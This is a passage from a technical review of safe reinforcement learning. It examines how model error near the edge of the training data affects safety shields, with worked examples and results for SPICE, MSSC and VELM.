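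If there is no disturbance and the model underestimates the next speed by 0.03 near the limit, a planner that holds the predicted speed at 1 drives the real car at 1.03 and violates the constraint at every step. If the model overestimates the speed by 0.03, the plan is too cautious, and the car drives at 0.97 and covers 3% less distance per step. Neither error would cause a violation at v = 0.5.

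A safety margin prevents some model errors from causing violations, but it reduces reward. If the planner aims for a speed of 1 − m and the model underestimates the speed by b, the real speed is 1 − m + b, which stays within the limit of 1 as long as b is at most m. However, the margin lowers the target speed at every step, including those where the model is right. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) therefore looks for the smallest margins that satisfy the constraints with a chosen probability.

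*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) measured the effect of such margins on a simulated robot that drives to goals while avoiding hazards. An episode ended at the first violation. On the easier of two tasks, widening the margin from zero to 0.5 metres reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 57% to 7%. The return peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 metres and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 metres. On the harder task, which had more obstacles, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 37% with no margin to 13% at 0.1 and 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at 0.5 metres. With so many obstacles and so wide a margin, the planner often found no nearby plan that met the constraint, and it had no fallback for those steps.

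Too much caution can therefore also cause violations. At margins of 0.1 metres or more, 93% to 98% of the violations followed a plan that the model had already marked as unsafe, so most were not dangers it had missed. Younger ran 30 episodes per setting with one trained model per task, so the individual percentages are imprecise.

A shielded agent may also return to the limit repeatedly. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, describe a policy that keeps proposing the shortest route through an unsafe region while the shield keeps braking, so the two "continuously fight for control". They suspect that this conflict explains the large variation in returns they observed. It would also mean that the shield makes many of its checks where the model is least reliable. They address the conflict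 by penalising the policy itself for unsafe behaviour.

### The data gap behind a shield

New data can correct model errors that make the shield too permissive, but may never correct those that make it too cautious. If the model underestimates the car's next speed, the shield lets the car go too fast. The car violates the constraint, and the recorded transition reveals the error. If the model overestimates the speed, the shield blocks a safe action, so the agent never records the transition that would reveal the error, which can then persist through any number of training rounds.

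Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study how far an agent can explore without ever violating a constraint. Their model gives a set of possible next states for every state and action. The feasible zone contains the state-action pairs from which the agent can stay safe whichever of these next states occur. The agent collects data only inside this zone, but once the zone is as large as the current model permits, it can grow only if the model becomes more certain about state-action pairs outside it. Like Berkenkamp and colleagues, they therefore assume Lipschitz continuity, with a known upper bound on the constant.

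Suppose a car has data up to v = 0.9, where full braking reduces its speed to 0.8. If the Lipschitz constant is at most 1.1, full braking from 0.95 must bring the speed within 1.1 × 0.05 = 0.055 of 0.8, so to at most 0.855, which is within the range of the data. The car can therefore safely visit 0.95, record data there and repeat the argument from the new edge. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and that the process ends if there are finitely many states and actions, though the final zone may be smaller than the true safe zone. In their experiments on classic control tasks, the zone expanded without any violations. A jump like the one at mountain car's wall would break the continuity assumption.

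*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a safety filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the constraints in mind. This seems to contradict the idea that a shield reduces performance, but the result concerns a filter that reliably keeps the agent in the safe set, which is a different case from a shield that blocks safe actions because its model lacks data.

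Engineers can also target the missing data. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) uses optimal control theory to characterise trajectories that barely avoid a violation, and concentrates data collection on them. In a car-racing application where a human driver and the system share control, the resulting filter learned faster and failed less often. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* mentions another option, which is to lift the shield gradually as the policy becomes safer. This lets the agent see more of the state space, but it removes protection where the model has the least data.

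### Average and worst-case error

Selection and active constraints both mean that the agent may visit the edge far more often than its training data did. Let the error bound fail with probability 0.001 per step in the interior and 0.2 at the edge, and let 1% of the training data lie at the edge. The average failure probability is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.003

If failures are independent, this average suggests a 74% chance of 100 steps without one. A plan that spends 10 of its 100 steps at the edge has a chance of only

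0.999⁹⁰ × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 10%

A plan that stays in the interior has a 90% chance. All three figures describe the same model, so its accuracy on held-out training data cannot determine how reliable a plan is.

The worst case is no more informative here. A guarantee of the form (1 − δ)^i must hold everywhere, so it has to use δ = 0.2, which gives 33% for five steps and about two in ten billion for 100. These bounds are correct but useless for a plan that spends most of its time in the interior.

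A bound can fail without the agent violating the constraint. The error may make the predicted state look less safe than the real one, the state may be far enough from the safety limit, or the agent may correct its course at the next step. If only one failure in ten at the edge led to a violation, and none in the interior did, the plan with 10 edge steps would have a 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, chance of staying safe.

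*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bounds how often a model makes large errors, using its mean error under the policy that collected the data. By Markov's inequality, the share of transitions with an error above t is at most the mean error divided by t. For a mean error of 0.001 and t = 0.01, up to 10% of transitions could exceed the threshold. The proof adds these probabilities over the steps of a run, so after ten steps the bound reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. The bound also applies only to the data-collecting policy in the real environment, and the proof needs continuity assumptions to extend it to runs simulated in the model.

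### Bounds on expected cost

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probability of a violation within the next n steps by simulating trajectories in a learned model. For the estimate to be accurate within a tolerance τ, their theorem requires the total variation distance between the model and the true dynamics to be at most τ/n at every state. For a tolerance of 0.1 over 20 steps, the distance must not exceed 0.005 anywhere, and 738 simulated trajectories are enough for 95% confidence. More trajectories reduce the sampling error but not the model's own error. Goodall and Belardinelli call their assumption about model error "quite strong" and suggest that it may only need to hold in the part of the state space relevant to safety. That part includes states near the safety limit, where data are often scarce.

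Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, bound the cost of a new policy by the cost of the old one, plus the change that the model predicts, plus an allowance for errors:

4K/(1 − γ) · [pq + γ/(1 − γ) · (p² + 2pq)]

Here p is the largest total variation distance between the two policies, q is the largest between the model and the environment, and K is the largest one-step inconsistency in the model's cost estimates. If each violation has a cost of 1, with γ = 0.99, K = 1 and p = 0.01, the allowance is about 4 for a perfect model and 12 for q = 0.01. A distance of 0.2 at a single edge state is enough to make q = 0.2, which raises the allowance to 163, above the maximum possible discounted total cost of 100.

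Zanger and colleagues replace the largest distances with averages in their algorithm, because the maxima are intractable to compute and could penalise policy updates too heavily. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) prove their theorem for an algorithm that evaluates each action by the worst next state possible under the model. They also train on the average instead, because it worked better, probably because the worst case was too conservative and hampered exploration. In both cases, the algorithm used in the experiments lacks the theorem's protection against rare large errors.

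Total variation has another weakness. As Asadi and colleagues point out, it equals 1 whenever two distributions do not overlap, however close they are. A deterministic model that predicts a speed of 0.500 instead of 0.501 is already at the maximum distance. Their own bound on the error in the expected total uses the size of the prediction error instead. Written for costs, it is

γCε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL))

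where C limits how fast the cost can change between neighbouring states. It requires γL < 1. For γ = 0.9, C = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 if L = 1 and 9 if L = 1.1. A cost of 0 below the speed limit and 1 above it has no finite C, so the bound does not cover a plain count of violations. It does cover a cost that rises gradually towards the limit.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds to the predicted cost of each step a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty at that state and action, rather than using a single worst-case error for the whole state space. It proves that the total is at least the true expected cost if the real dynamics are in the model's set of plausible dynamics. The penalty is small for a trajectory through well-covered states and large for one along the edge of the input space. A spline that assumes the same residual variance everywhere cannot supply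 such a penalty.

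## SPICE: a spline model inside a safety shield

SPICE, short for Symbolic Preconditions for Constrained Exploration, puts a MARS model of the dynamics inside a shield. Whenever the policy proposes an action, SPICE replaces this model with a linear approximation around the current state. It then works backwards from the safety constraint to find the sequences of five actions that keep the approximate system safe. It picks the one whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal, executes that action, and starts again at the next time step.

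A violation can therefore occur because the spline is wrong, because the linear approximation differs from the spline, or because five steps are too few to detect the danger. Anderson and colleagues tested the complete system on ten tasks. It committed far fewer violations than two alternatives on some tasks, and about as many or more on others.

### A linear approximation of the spline

To check infinitely many action sequences at once, a shield needs a model that is simple enough for algebra. SPICE uses a first-order Taylor approximation of the spline, centred on the current state and the proposed action:

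s′ = As + Ba + c + Δ

Here s is the state, a is the action, A and B are matrices, and c is a constant vector. Δ is everything the linear part does not capture, and each of its components lies between −ε and ε.

For a sum of single hinges, the linear part is the straight piece of the spline the system is currently on. It matches the spline exactly until the plan crosses a knot. If the slope changes by 0.5 at a knot and the plan runs 0.04 past it, the linear prediction is off by 0.02, twice the largest disturbance in the speed-limit example. Products of hinges also curve between knots.

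Anderson and colleagues derive the allowance for this error from "a normal Taylor series analysis". The textbook estimate of a Taylor error uses the second derivative, which for a hinge function is zero everywhere except at the knot, where it does not exist. The estimate would therefore miss the error from crossing a knot. A sound allowance has to include the change of slope at every knot the plan might cross.

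Another problem is that SPICE centres the approximation on the proposed action, which the shield often rejects. If the policy proposes full throttle and the shield chooses braking instead, SPICE predicts the effect of braking from the slope at full throttle.

### Working backwards from the constraint

The weakest precondition of a program is the least restrictive condition on its input that guarantees a given condition on its output. Edsger Dijkstra developed the idea in the 1970s for proving programs correct. For example, if a program adds 1 to its input x, the weakest precondition for a positive output is x > −1. In SPICE, the program is one step of the linear model, and the condition on its output is that the next state is safe.

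The speed-limit example shows the calculation for two steps. The car travels at v₀ = 0.9, the limit is 1, and the disturbance is at most ε = 0.01. The constraint covers both future speeds:

v₁ ≤ 1 and v₂ ≤ 1

The model gives v₂ as v₁ + 0.1a₁ plus a disturbance. Substituting this, with the disturbance at its worst value, removes v₂:

v₁ ≤ 1 and v₁ + 0.1a₁ + 0.01 ≤ 1

Substituting v₁ in the same way leaves only the current speed and the two actions:

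v₀ + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1 and v₀ + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1

With v₀ = 0.9, these simplify to a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. A first acceleration of 0.9 is acceptable if the car may brake in the second step. Anderson and colleagues draw the permitted region as a triangle with no negative accelerations, which limits the first acceleration to 0.8. For a proposed acceleration of 1, their shield returns 0.8.

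The same substitution works for any linear constraint p·s ≤ q. Each step back multiplies p by A and adds another worst-case error, so the total allowance after k steps is

ε · (‖p‖ + ‖pA‖ + … + ‖pA^(k−1)‖)

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. For the speed limit this is kε, or 5ε over SPICE's horizon. For a limit on the car's position it is 6ε over five steps, because errors in speed also move the car. The shield subtracts this allowance from the room that is left before the limit.

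### The nearest safe action

The calculation leaves a set of linear inequalities in the next five actions. SPICE looks for the solution that minimises the squared distance between the first action and the proposal. The other four actions do not affect this distance and serve only to show that a safe continuation exists. Because the objective is quadratic and the inequalities are linear, this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly enough for SPICE to run one at every time step. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Action Projection*, action projection of this kind is widely used.

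When the shield rejects a proposed action, it substitutes the nearest safe action, which lies on the border of the permitted set. The corrected action therefore has no safety margin beyond the allowance ε.

Obstacles make the calculation harder because the space around an obstacle is not convex. A robot avoids a rectangle if it stays to the left, to the right, above or below. Each of these four regions has linear borders. The robot could be in any of them at each of the five steps, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. SPICE considers only plans that stay in one region for the whole horizon, so it solves four programs.

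This shortcut rules out some safe plans. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a robot that is safe if x ≥ 2 or y ≤ 1. A plan that passes through (1.98, 0.99) and then (2.05, 1.05) is safe at both points, but it satisfies only y ≤ 1 at the first and only x ≥ 2 at the second, so SPICE rejects it. The robot has to enter the area where both conditions hold and stay there long enough to switch from one to the other.

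### The theorem's two assumptions

SPICE's safety guarantee, Theorem 1, is the (1 − δ)^i bound from the first section. It assumes that the spline is accurate and that the linear approximation is sound, meaning that for every action and every state the system can reach within the horizon, the spline's prediction lies within the set that the linear model allows.

Anderson and colleagues use the letter ε both for the distance between the linear approximation and the spline and for the distance between the spline and reality. The shield has to allow for the sum of the two errors, since they can point in the same direction. If the linear approximation can be off by 0.02 and the spline by 0.03, Δ must go up to 0.05.

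The SPICE paper also gives a formula for the largest δ that achieves a desired level of safety, but the formula does not follow from the theorem. To be safe with probability 95% over five steps, (1 − δ)⁵ must be at least 0.95, so δ can be at most about 0.010. The printed formula, 1 − 0.95/e⁴, would allow a δ of 0.98, so a user who relied on it could accept a model that is nearly always wrong.

A second theorem bounds the average gap in return between SPICE's policies and the best safe policy. Part of the bound shrinks with longer training, but the terms for the model's error and for the frequency of the shield's interventions do not. If the best safe policy keeps the system near the safety limit, the shield may intervene often and the spline may be least accurate there, so the theorem allows a lasting loss of reward on such tasks.

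### The example with a wrong slope

Suppose one unit of acceleration raises the speed by 0.10 at low speeds but by 0.13 near the limit. If most of the data come from low speeds, the fitted effect may be 0.10 everywhere. The shield carries out the same calculation as before and approves an acceleration of 0.8. The real speed is then

0.9 + 0.13 × 0.8 = 1.004

The car breaks the limit even without a disturbance. With disturbances spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, it does so in 70% of cases.

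The quadratic program worked correctly, and the theorem is valid. At this speed and acceleration, the model's error is 0.024 without a disturbance and at least 0.014 with one, so it always exceeds ε = 0.01. The accuracy assumption therefore holds only for δ = 1, which makes the theorem's lower bound on the probability of safety zero.

A larger ε restores safety. An allowance of 0.034 covers the model's error of 0.024 and the disturbance of 0.01. The two-step condition becomes

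0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.068 ≤ 1

With non-negative accelerations, the largest permitted a₀ falls from 0.8 to 0.32. The real speed after this acceleration is at most 0.952, far below the limit. A model with the correct slope would need only ε = 0.01 and allow accelerations up to 0.62, so the larger ε rules out about half of the safe accelerations.

Even an ε of 0.034 does not meet the theorem's condition if the car can accelerate at 1, because the error there can reach 0.04. Raising ε to 0.04 reduces the permitted acceleration to 0.2.

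The allowance for model error grows with the horizon and applies at every speed, including those where the model is accurate. Over five steps, an ε of 0.034 adds up to 0.17, so a plan to hold a constant speed passes only up to 0.83. At higher speeds, the plan has to include braking. An allowance that varied with the state would avoid most of this restriction, but SPICE's accuracy assumption uses a single ε for all states and actions.

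### How the software treats the edges

The safety of SPICE depends on ε, but Anderson and colleagues report neither its value nor the spline's settings, and they describe no procedure for estimating the spline's own error from data. The command in the SPICE instructions for repeating the experiments specifies only the task and one option of the policy-learning algorithm, so ε and the spline settings take the code's default values.

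If SPICE uses py-earth's default settings, its model contains no products of hinges, because the default maximum degree is 1. The predicted next speed is one function of speed plus another function of acceleration, so the effect of acceleration is the same at every speed. The model therefore cannot represent an effect of 0.10 at low speeds and 0.13 near the limit. More data near the limit would only move the fitted effect closer to 0.13 and further from 0.10.

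The endspan setting prevents knots among the last few observations. To save time, py-earth by default also tests only some of the remaining values as knots when there are more than 100 observations. With 1,000 transitions it tests every tenth value of each variable, and with 10,000 every hundredth. Up to about 1% of the recorded speeds can therefore lie beyond the last possible knot, however long the agent drives. The user can change both settings, but the R package's manual page on RDocumentation warns against reducing endspan when predictions near the limits of the data matter, and in a shield these are often the most important predictions.

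Clipped states are a separate difficulty. A MARS model has no built-in observation bounds, so it can predict a position beyond a wall, which can be harmless for a shield. In the standard version of mountain car, a model fitted only to the open valley might predict a position of −1.24 where the simulator stops the car at −1.2. If −1.2 is also the safety limit, the prediction is worse than the real outcome, and the shield correctly blocks the action. After some collisions, the training data include clipped positions, which shifts the fit towards them. The model may then predict that a car just before the wall will stop short of it, which could make the shield too permissive.

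The descriptions of SPICE and its test tasks do not mention clipping. In the tasks' version of mountain car, the car must not go over the crest of the left hill, so results on this task may not reflect how a spline behaves at a wall.

### Results on ten tasks

The test tasks come from Anderson and colleagues' work on REVEL, the forerunner of SPICE. Four are driving tasks with a speed limit, in one or two dimensions and with or without noise. In obstacle and obstacle2, a robot has to reach a goal without touching an obstacle, which is off to the side in the first task and directly in the way in the second. In car-racing, the agent drives around an obstacle and back. In acc, short for adaptive cruise control, it follows another car as closely as possible while that car accelerates at random. The remaining tasks are mountain-car and pendulum. In pendulum, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright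 without exceeding a set angular speed.

Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with two other methods. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) has no dynamics model and adjusts the policy to keep the expected number of violations low. The other method uses a safety critic, a neural network that predicts whether an action will lead to a violation later. If the critic rejects an action, the system draws new ones from the policy until the critic accepts one. The critic's original code was not available, so they implemented their own version in SPICE's code, replacing only the shield. Each method trained for up to 48 hours on each task, with nine random seeds.

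| Task | SPICE | Safety critic | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle2 | 1,861 | 1,773 | 5,592 |
| pendulum | 1,211 | 2,610 | 1,933 |
| car-racing | 1,169 | 1,047 | 2,047 |
| acc | 286 | 137 | 684 |
| road-2d | 41 | 64 | 103 |
| noisy-road-2d | 31 | 37 | 286 |
| mountain-car | 6 | 2,389 | 2,374 |
| obstacle | 2 | 124 | 708 |
| noisy-road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| road | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SPICE had fewer violations during training than CPO on all eight tasks where any occurred. On average over these tasks (geometric mean), CPO had 9.48 times as many violations as SPICE, and the safety critic had 3.77 times as many. In most tasks, SPICE's return was close to CPO's and about the same as the critic's.

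The mountain-car and obstacle tasks account for nearly all of SPICE's advantage over the critic. Without them, the critic had only 1.09 times as many violations as SPICE. On acc, the critic had less than half as many. It also had fewer on car-racing and obstacle2, though the differences of 10% and 5% may be due to chance.

The most striking result, 6 violations for SPICE against 2,374 for CPO on mountain-car, also depends on how CPO was run. In their work on REVEL, Anderson and colleagues lowered CPO's tolerance for violations and counted 3.6 per run on a task of the same name. An ordinary learning algorithm with a penalty for violations had none. These are averages over five runs and so not directly comparable with the table, but they show that a method can be safe on this task without a shield.

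Three tasks (car-racing, obstacle2 and pendulum) produced 92% of SPICE's violations. Obstacle and obstacle2 differ mainly in the obstacle's position. SPICE had two violations in obstacle, where the obstacle is off to the side, and 1,861 in obstacle2, where it is in the way. This could be because a shortest path around an obstacle runs along its edge, so the agent spends more time near the safety limit, where small errors matter. It could also be because the agent has to turn a corner, which is where SPICE's restriction to one safe region per plan rules out the most plans.

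### Long horizons and infeasible shields

Anderson and colleagues also varied the horizon and found that SPICE was not very safe on most tasks with a horizon of one step. Their robot example suggests why. After one step, the robot's position is x₀ + 0.1v₀, which does not depend on the action. The action first affects the position one step later, and only by 0.01a₀. A one-step shield can therefore detect an imminent collision but cannot prevent it.

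Five steps can also be too few, even with a perfect model. Suppose a robot moves straight towards a wall under the same equations, without noise, and its strongest braking is a = −1. From a speed of 1, it needs a distance of 0.55 to stop, so if the wall is 0.45 away, it can't avoid a collision. But if it coasts for one step and then brakes, it travels only 0.44 in five steps, so a five-step shield approves coasting. After that step, the wall is 0.35 away and the robot would travel 0.40 in five steps even under full braking, so no action passes the shield's check.

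A shield is infeasible when no action sequence satisfies its constraints. Theorem 1 excludes this case by assuming realisable safety, which means that the shield's constraints remain satisfiable from the starting state. This condition appears in the appendix, but the version in the main text requires only a safe starting state. That is not enough, because a robot at speed 1 and 0.35 from the wall is still in a safe state but will hit the wall within five steps.

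Longer horizons should solve this problem, and they did reduce violations on the obstacle task. But very long horizons increased violations on acc, mountain-car and noisy-road-2d. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to errors in both the spline and its linear approximation, which accumulate over the horizon. The predictions become so imprecise that the constraints may have no solution.

This can happen in the speed-limit example if full braking reduces the speed by only 0.02 per step and ε is 0.034. Each additional step in the horizon then adds 0.014 more to the allowance than braking removes from the speed. With a horizon of five, the shield finds no safe action above a speed of 0.93, and with a horizon of 20 it finds none above 0.72. If braking reduced the speed by more than 0.034 per step, a longer horizon would not cause this problem.

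When the shield's constraints have no solution, SPICE still has to return an action, so it switches to a simple backup controller, which cannot always keep the system safe. Excessive caution can therefore cause violations, as it did for Younger's planner when the safety margin was too wide. Anderson and colleagues chose a horizon of five steps as a compromise for all ten tasks and note that tuning it for each task could improve the results. *Safer Policies via Affine Representations using Koopman Dynamics*, by Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, describes a later system, SPARKD, which can relax the constraints on later steps so that its optimization problem always has a solution.

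### A task that the spline could not fit

The doctoral thesis *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (Anderson, 2023) reports a clearer failure of the model. Anderson applied SPICE to a task with more state variables, taken from a collection of simulated robot tasks called Safety Gym. SPICE's class of models could not represent the dynamics accurately, and the shield found no safe action from any starting state. Anderson does not say whether the allowance for errors was too large or the predictions themselves were unsafe. Either way, the system depended entirely on its backup controller. Ambadkar and colleagues note that earlier symbolic shields were often limited to four or fewer state variables.

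Anderson therefore developed a second system, Model-Based Shielding with Safety Critics (MSSC), which uses neural networks throughout. Its dynamics model is an ensemble of five networks, each of which predicts the mean and variance of the next state from the current state and action. Whenever the system queries the model, it picks one of the five at random, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit the errors of any single network.

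MSSC trains two policies. The main policy learns to collect reward in the real environment. A backup policy learns inside the model to avoid unsafe states, and a critic learns alongside it to estimate the probability that an action leads to a violation. If the critic's estimate for the main policy's action exceeds a threshold, the backup policy takes over. The backup policy can fail as often as necessary during training because those failures occur only in the model.

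This arrangement has no explicit error bound like the one in Theorem 1. Anderson argues that the states the critic classifies as safe form a set that the system never leaves, but the argument assumes an accurate critic. The critic learns from the ensemble, which is trained on few real transitions near the safety limit. Experiments are needed to show whether a backup policy trained in the model also works in reality.

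On four of the ten tasks, the results were as follows:

| Task | Violations, SPICE | Violations, MSSC | Final return, SPICE | Final return, MSSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acc | 18 | 33 | 445 | 564 |
| noisy-road-2d | 15 | 6 | −326 | −561 |
| pendulum | 64 | 29 | −0.371 | −0.043 |
| road-2d | 24 | 0 | −527 | −510 |

MSSC had fewer violations on three of the four tasks and a higher return on three. Nearly all of its violations occurred before it had built its first model, when it had no shield. After that, it had only four violations, all on acc. MSSC also learned a precise model and an accurate critic on the Safety Gym task where SPICE had failed.

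The thesis's counts for SPICE are much lower here than in the earlier comparison: 18 instead of 286 on acc, and 64 instead of 1,211 on pendulum. Counts from the two experiments should not be compared directly. On each of the four tasks, SPICE and the safety critic rank in the same order in both experiments, so their ranking is more reliable than the size of the differences.

Anderson gives two possible reasons for MSSC's advantage. MSSC's critic accounts for the long-term consequences of an action, whereas SPICE checks only a few steps ahead. MSSC's neural networks may also predict future states more precisely than SPICE's simpler model.

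### Edge error, linearisation and short horizon

None of these experiments shows how many violations came from the spline's errors near the edge of its data. The comparison with the safety critic changes only the shield, so it does not show what a better dynamics model would achieve. The comparison with MSSC changes the model, the shield and the way the policy learns together. Where SPICE did worse than the critic, Anderson and colleagues suggest the linear approximation and the short horizon as possible reasons, but they do not discuss errors near the edge separately.

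In the speed-limit tasks, the best policy drives close to the limit, yet SPICE had few violations or none. If these tasks use the equations of the speed-limit example, the dynamics are linear and an action changes the speed in the next step. A spline can then fit the dynamics exactly, its linear approximation is also exact, and a short horizon is enough. Low violation counts would therefore be expected, but they fit all three explanations equally well.

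The robot in obstacle2 may have linear dynamics, like the robot in the worked example. In that case, a spline could extrapolate correctly beyond its data, and the 1,861 violations would be more likely to come from the short horizon, the restriction to one safe region or the backup controller. Pendulum is a better candidate for model error because gravity makes its dynamics nonlinear and the constraint applies to the angular speed, which the action can change directly. But the spline and its linear approximation could both be wrong there.

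Some violations may be unrelated to these causes, because SPICE has no shield in its first round and the table does not count that round separately. For MSSC, nearly all violations occurred during the unshielded start.

A record of each violation could distinguish the causes if it contained the real next state, the spline's prediction, the linear model's prediction, and whether the quadratic program had a solution. A large gap between the spline's prediction and the real next state would indicate a model error, and the distance to the nearest training example would show whether it happened near the edge. A large gap between the two predictions would indicate a linearisation error. If both gaps were small in the steps before the shield became infeasible, the horizon was probably too short.

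## VELM: symbolic formulas in place of splines

VELM (Verified Exploration through Learned Models) runs the same cycle as SPICE but uses a formula as its dynamics model. Its shield covers the whole task, whereas SPICE checks only the next five steps. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) tested VELM on ten tasks. VELM committed almost no violations after the first round, which has no shield.

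A formula can stay accurate far outside the range of its training data if it has the same form as the real dynamics. Whether a search finds that form depends on which operators it can use and how well the data distinguish the right form from similar ones.

### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for an equation that fits a dataset, choosing both its structure and its constants, whereas fitting a linear model or a polynomial of fixed degree chooses only the constants. The score for each candidate equation usually rewards simplicity as well as accuracy, as *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025) explains. VELM uses Operon, a genetic programming tool that keeps a population of formulas, alters and recombines them, and retains those that score best.

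The user normally chooses which functions the formulas may contain, which gives some control over the result, as *Interpretable Robotic Friction Learning via Symbolic Regression* (2025) notes. VELM's grammar allows addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine and cosine, applied to variables and constants. Wang and Zhu chose these operators because they appear in the equations of many control systems.

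For cart-pole, VELM found one equation for each of the four state variables. Here x is the position of the cart, θ is the tilt of the pole from upright in radians, a dot marks a rate of change, and u is the force on the cart. The primes mark the values one time step (0.02 seconds) later. In one step, x changes by 0.02ẋ and θ by 0.02θ̇. With the terms rearranged, the equations for the two rates of change are:

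ẋ′ − ẋ = 0.019u − 0.007 sin(2θ) − 0.001 sin θ − 0.001u · sin θ · sin(0.999θ)
θ̇′ − θ̇ = 0.02 sin θ cos θ − 0.029u cos θ − (0.001ẋ + 0.001θ̇ + 0.002θ̇²) · sin θ cos θ + 0.3 cos(θ − 1.58)

Much of this is recognisable physics. Since 1.58 is close to π/2, the last term is nearly 0.3 sin θ, the pull of gravity on a tilted pole. The term −0.007 sin(2θ) describes how the falling pole pushes the cart, and it agrees with the true equations to the printed precision.

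### The cart-pole formula outside its data

Suppose the cart and the pole are at rest and no force acts on the cart. The formula then predicts an angular velocity of

0.02 sin θ cos θ + 0.3 cos(θ − 1.58)

after one step. The physics of the standard cart-pole gives

0.196 sin θ / (0.667 − 0.045 cos² θ)

Suppose also that the data end at a tilt of 0.2 radians, or about 11°. A spline made of straight pieces can fit the true function closely up to that point, but beyond it continues at its last slope of about 0.31.

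| Tilt (radians) | True value | VELM's formula | Spline continued from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| 1.0 | 0.252 | 0.260 | 0.308 |
| 1.5 | 0.293 | 0.300 | 0.461 |

At 0.2 radians the spline is slightly more accurate than the formula. At 1.5 radians, with the pole almost horizontal, the spline is 57% too high and the formula only 2%.

This advantage requires the search to find the right form, and a good fit within the training range does not prove that it has. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) therefore tests formulas on inputs outside that range, and treats a low error there as a sign that the search found the true equation. In the cart-pole example, 0.3θ and 0.3 sin θ differ by only 0.0004 at a tilt of 0.2. With noisier data, a search that rewards simplicity might return 0.3θ, which is too high by about 0.15 at a tilt of 1.5.

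The printed equations have faults of this kind. A swinging pole pulls on the cart with a force that grows with the square of the pole's angular velocity, but the equation for ẋ has no such term. At a tilt of 0.2 radians and an angular velocity of 1 radian per second, the missing term would change the cart's speed by only 0.0002 per step. At 1 radian and 5 radians per second, the change would be 0.02, about as much as a force of one newton would cause. The equation for θ̇ also includes the cart's speed, which has no effect on the pole if the track is frictionless. The error from this term is tiny at low speeds and grows with the cart's speed.

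### Reachable sets for the whole task

VELM surrounds the formula f with an error band:

F(s, a) = f(s, a) + [−ε, ε]

VELM sets ε to the largest distance between a recorded next state and the formula's prediction. When the policy trains in the model, VELM draws a random error of at most ε at each step. Its safety verification allows for every error up to that size.

Verification uses reachability analysis, which calculates, for each step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. If the car from the speed-limit example has a starting speed between 0 and 0.1, ε = 0.01 and the controller a = 0.8 − v, its next speed is 0.9v + 0.08, plus or minus 0.01. After one step the speed is between 0.07 and 0.18, and after two steps between 0.133 and 0.252. The upper end rises towards 0.9 but never passes it, so the controller respects the speed limit of 1 for a task of any length.

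The calculation can cover a long task because the controller reacts to the current speed, and this reaction shrinks earlier errors by 10% per step. SPICE plans a fixed sequence of actions, so its allowance for the same car grows by 0.01 per step and would equal the entire speed limit of 1 after 100 steps.

A neural policy is much harder to verify. For exact methods, the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). VELM therefore trains a simpler controller that imitates the neural policy:

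a = Kₜ · s + bₜ

The controller is linear in the state and has separate coefficients Kₜ and bₜ for each time step t. VELM computes its reachable sets with Flow\*, a program that represents each set by a polynomial and an interval for the remaining error. The sets may be larger than necessary, so VELM can fail to verify a safe controller. But if the sets contain no unsafe state, the controller is safe in the model.

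Training minimises the squared difference between the two controllers' actions plus λ times a safety loss. The safety loss is the largest amount by which any state in the reachable sets breaks the constraint, so a value of zero proves that the constraint holds in all of them. Because the verifier supplies no gradient, VELM changes the coefficients slightly in random directions and compares the resulting losses. It raises λ until the safety loss reaches zero.

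### A shield made of verified sets

The neural policy still controls the real system most of the time. Let S₀, S₁, …, S_H be the verified sets for a task of H steps. When the policy proposes an action at step t, the shield calculates the band of possible next states. If the whole band lies inside one set Sᵢ with i ≤ t + 1, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it finds the latest set Sᵢ that contains the current state and applies the linear controller's action for step i. That action leads from Sᵢ into Sᵢ₊₁, so the next state is again in a verified set.

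The proof requires i ≤ t when the linear controller takes over, since otherwise the verified steps could run out before the task ends. The printed algorithm omits this condition. VELM computes the sets once for each new policy, whereas SPICE has to solve an optimisation problem at every time step.

VELM's guarantee has the same form as SPICE's, (1 − δ)^t after t steps, where δ is an upper bound on the probability that the real next state falls outside the band. In VELM, however, t counts the steps of the whole task. For 95% safety over 200 steps, δ can be at most 0.00026, or about one such miss in 3,900 transitions. Wang and Zhu's formula for the permitted δ has the same flaw as SPICE's and would allow a value close to 1.

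VELM removes two of SPICE's weaknesses, the linear approximation and the short horizon. Its safety therefore depends almost entirely on the formula and ε.

### Clipping and contact

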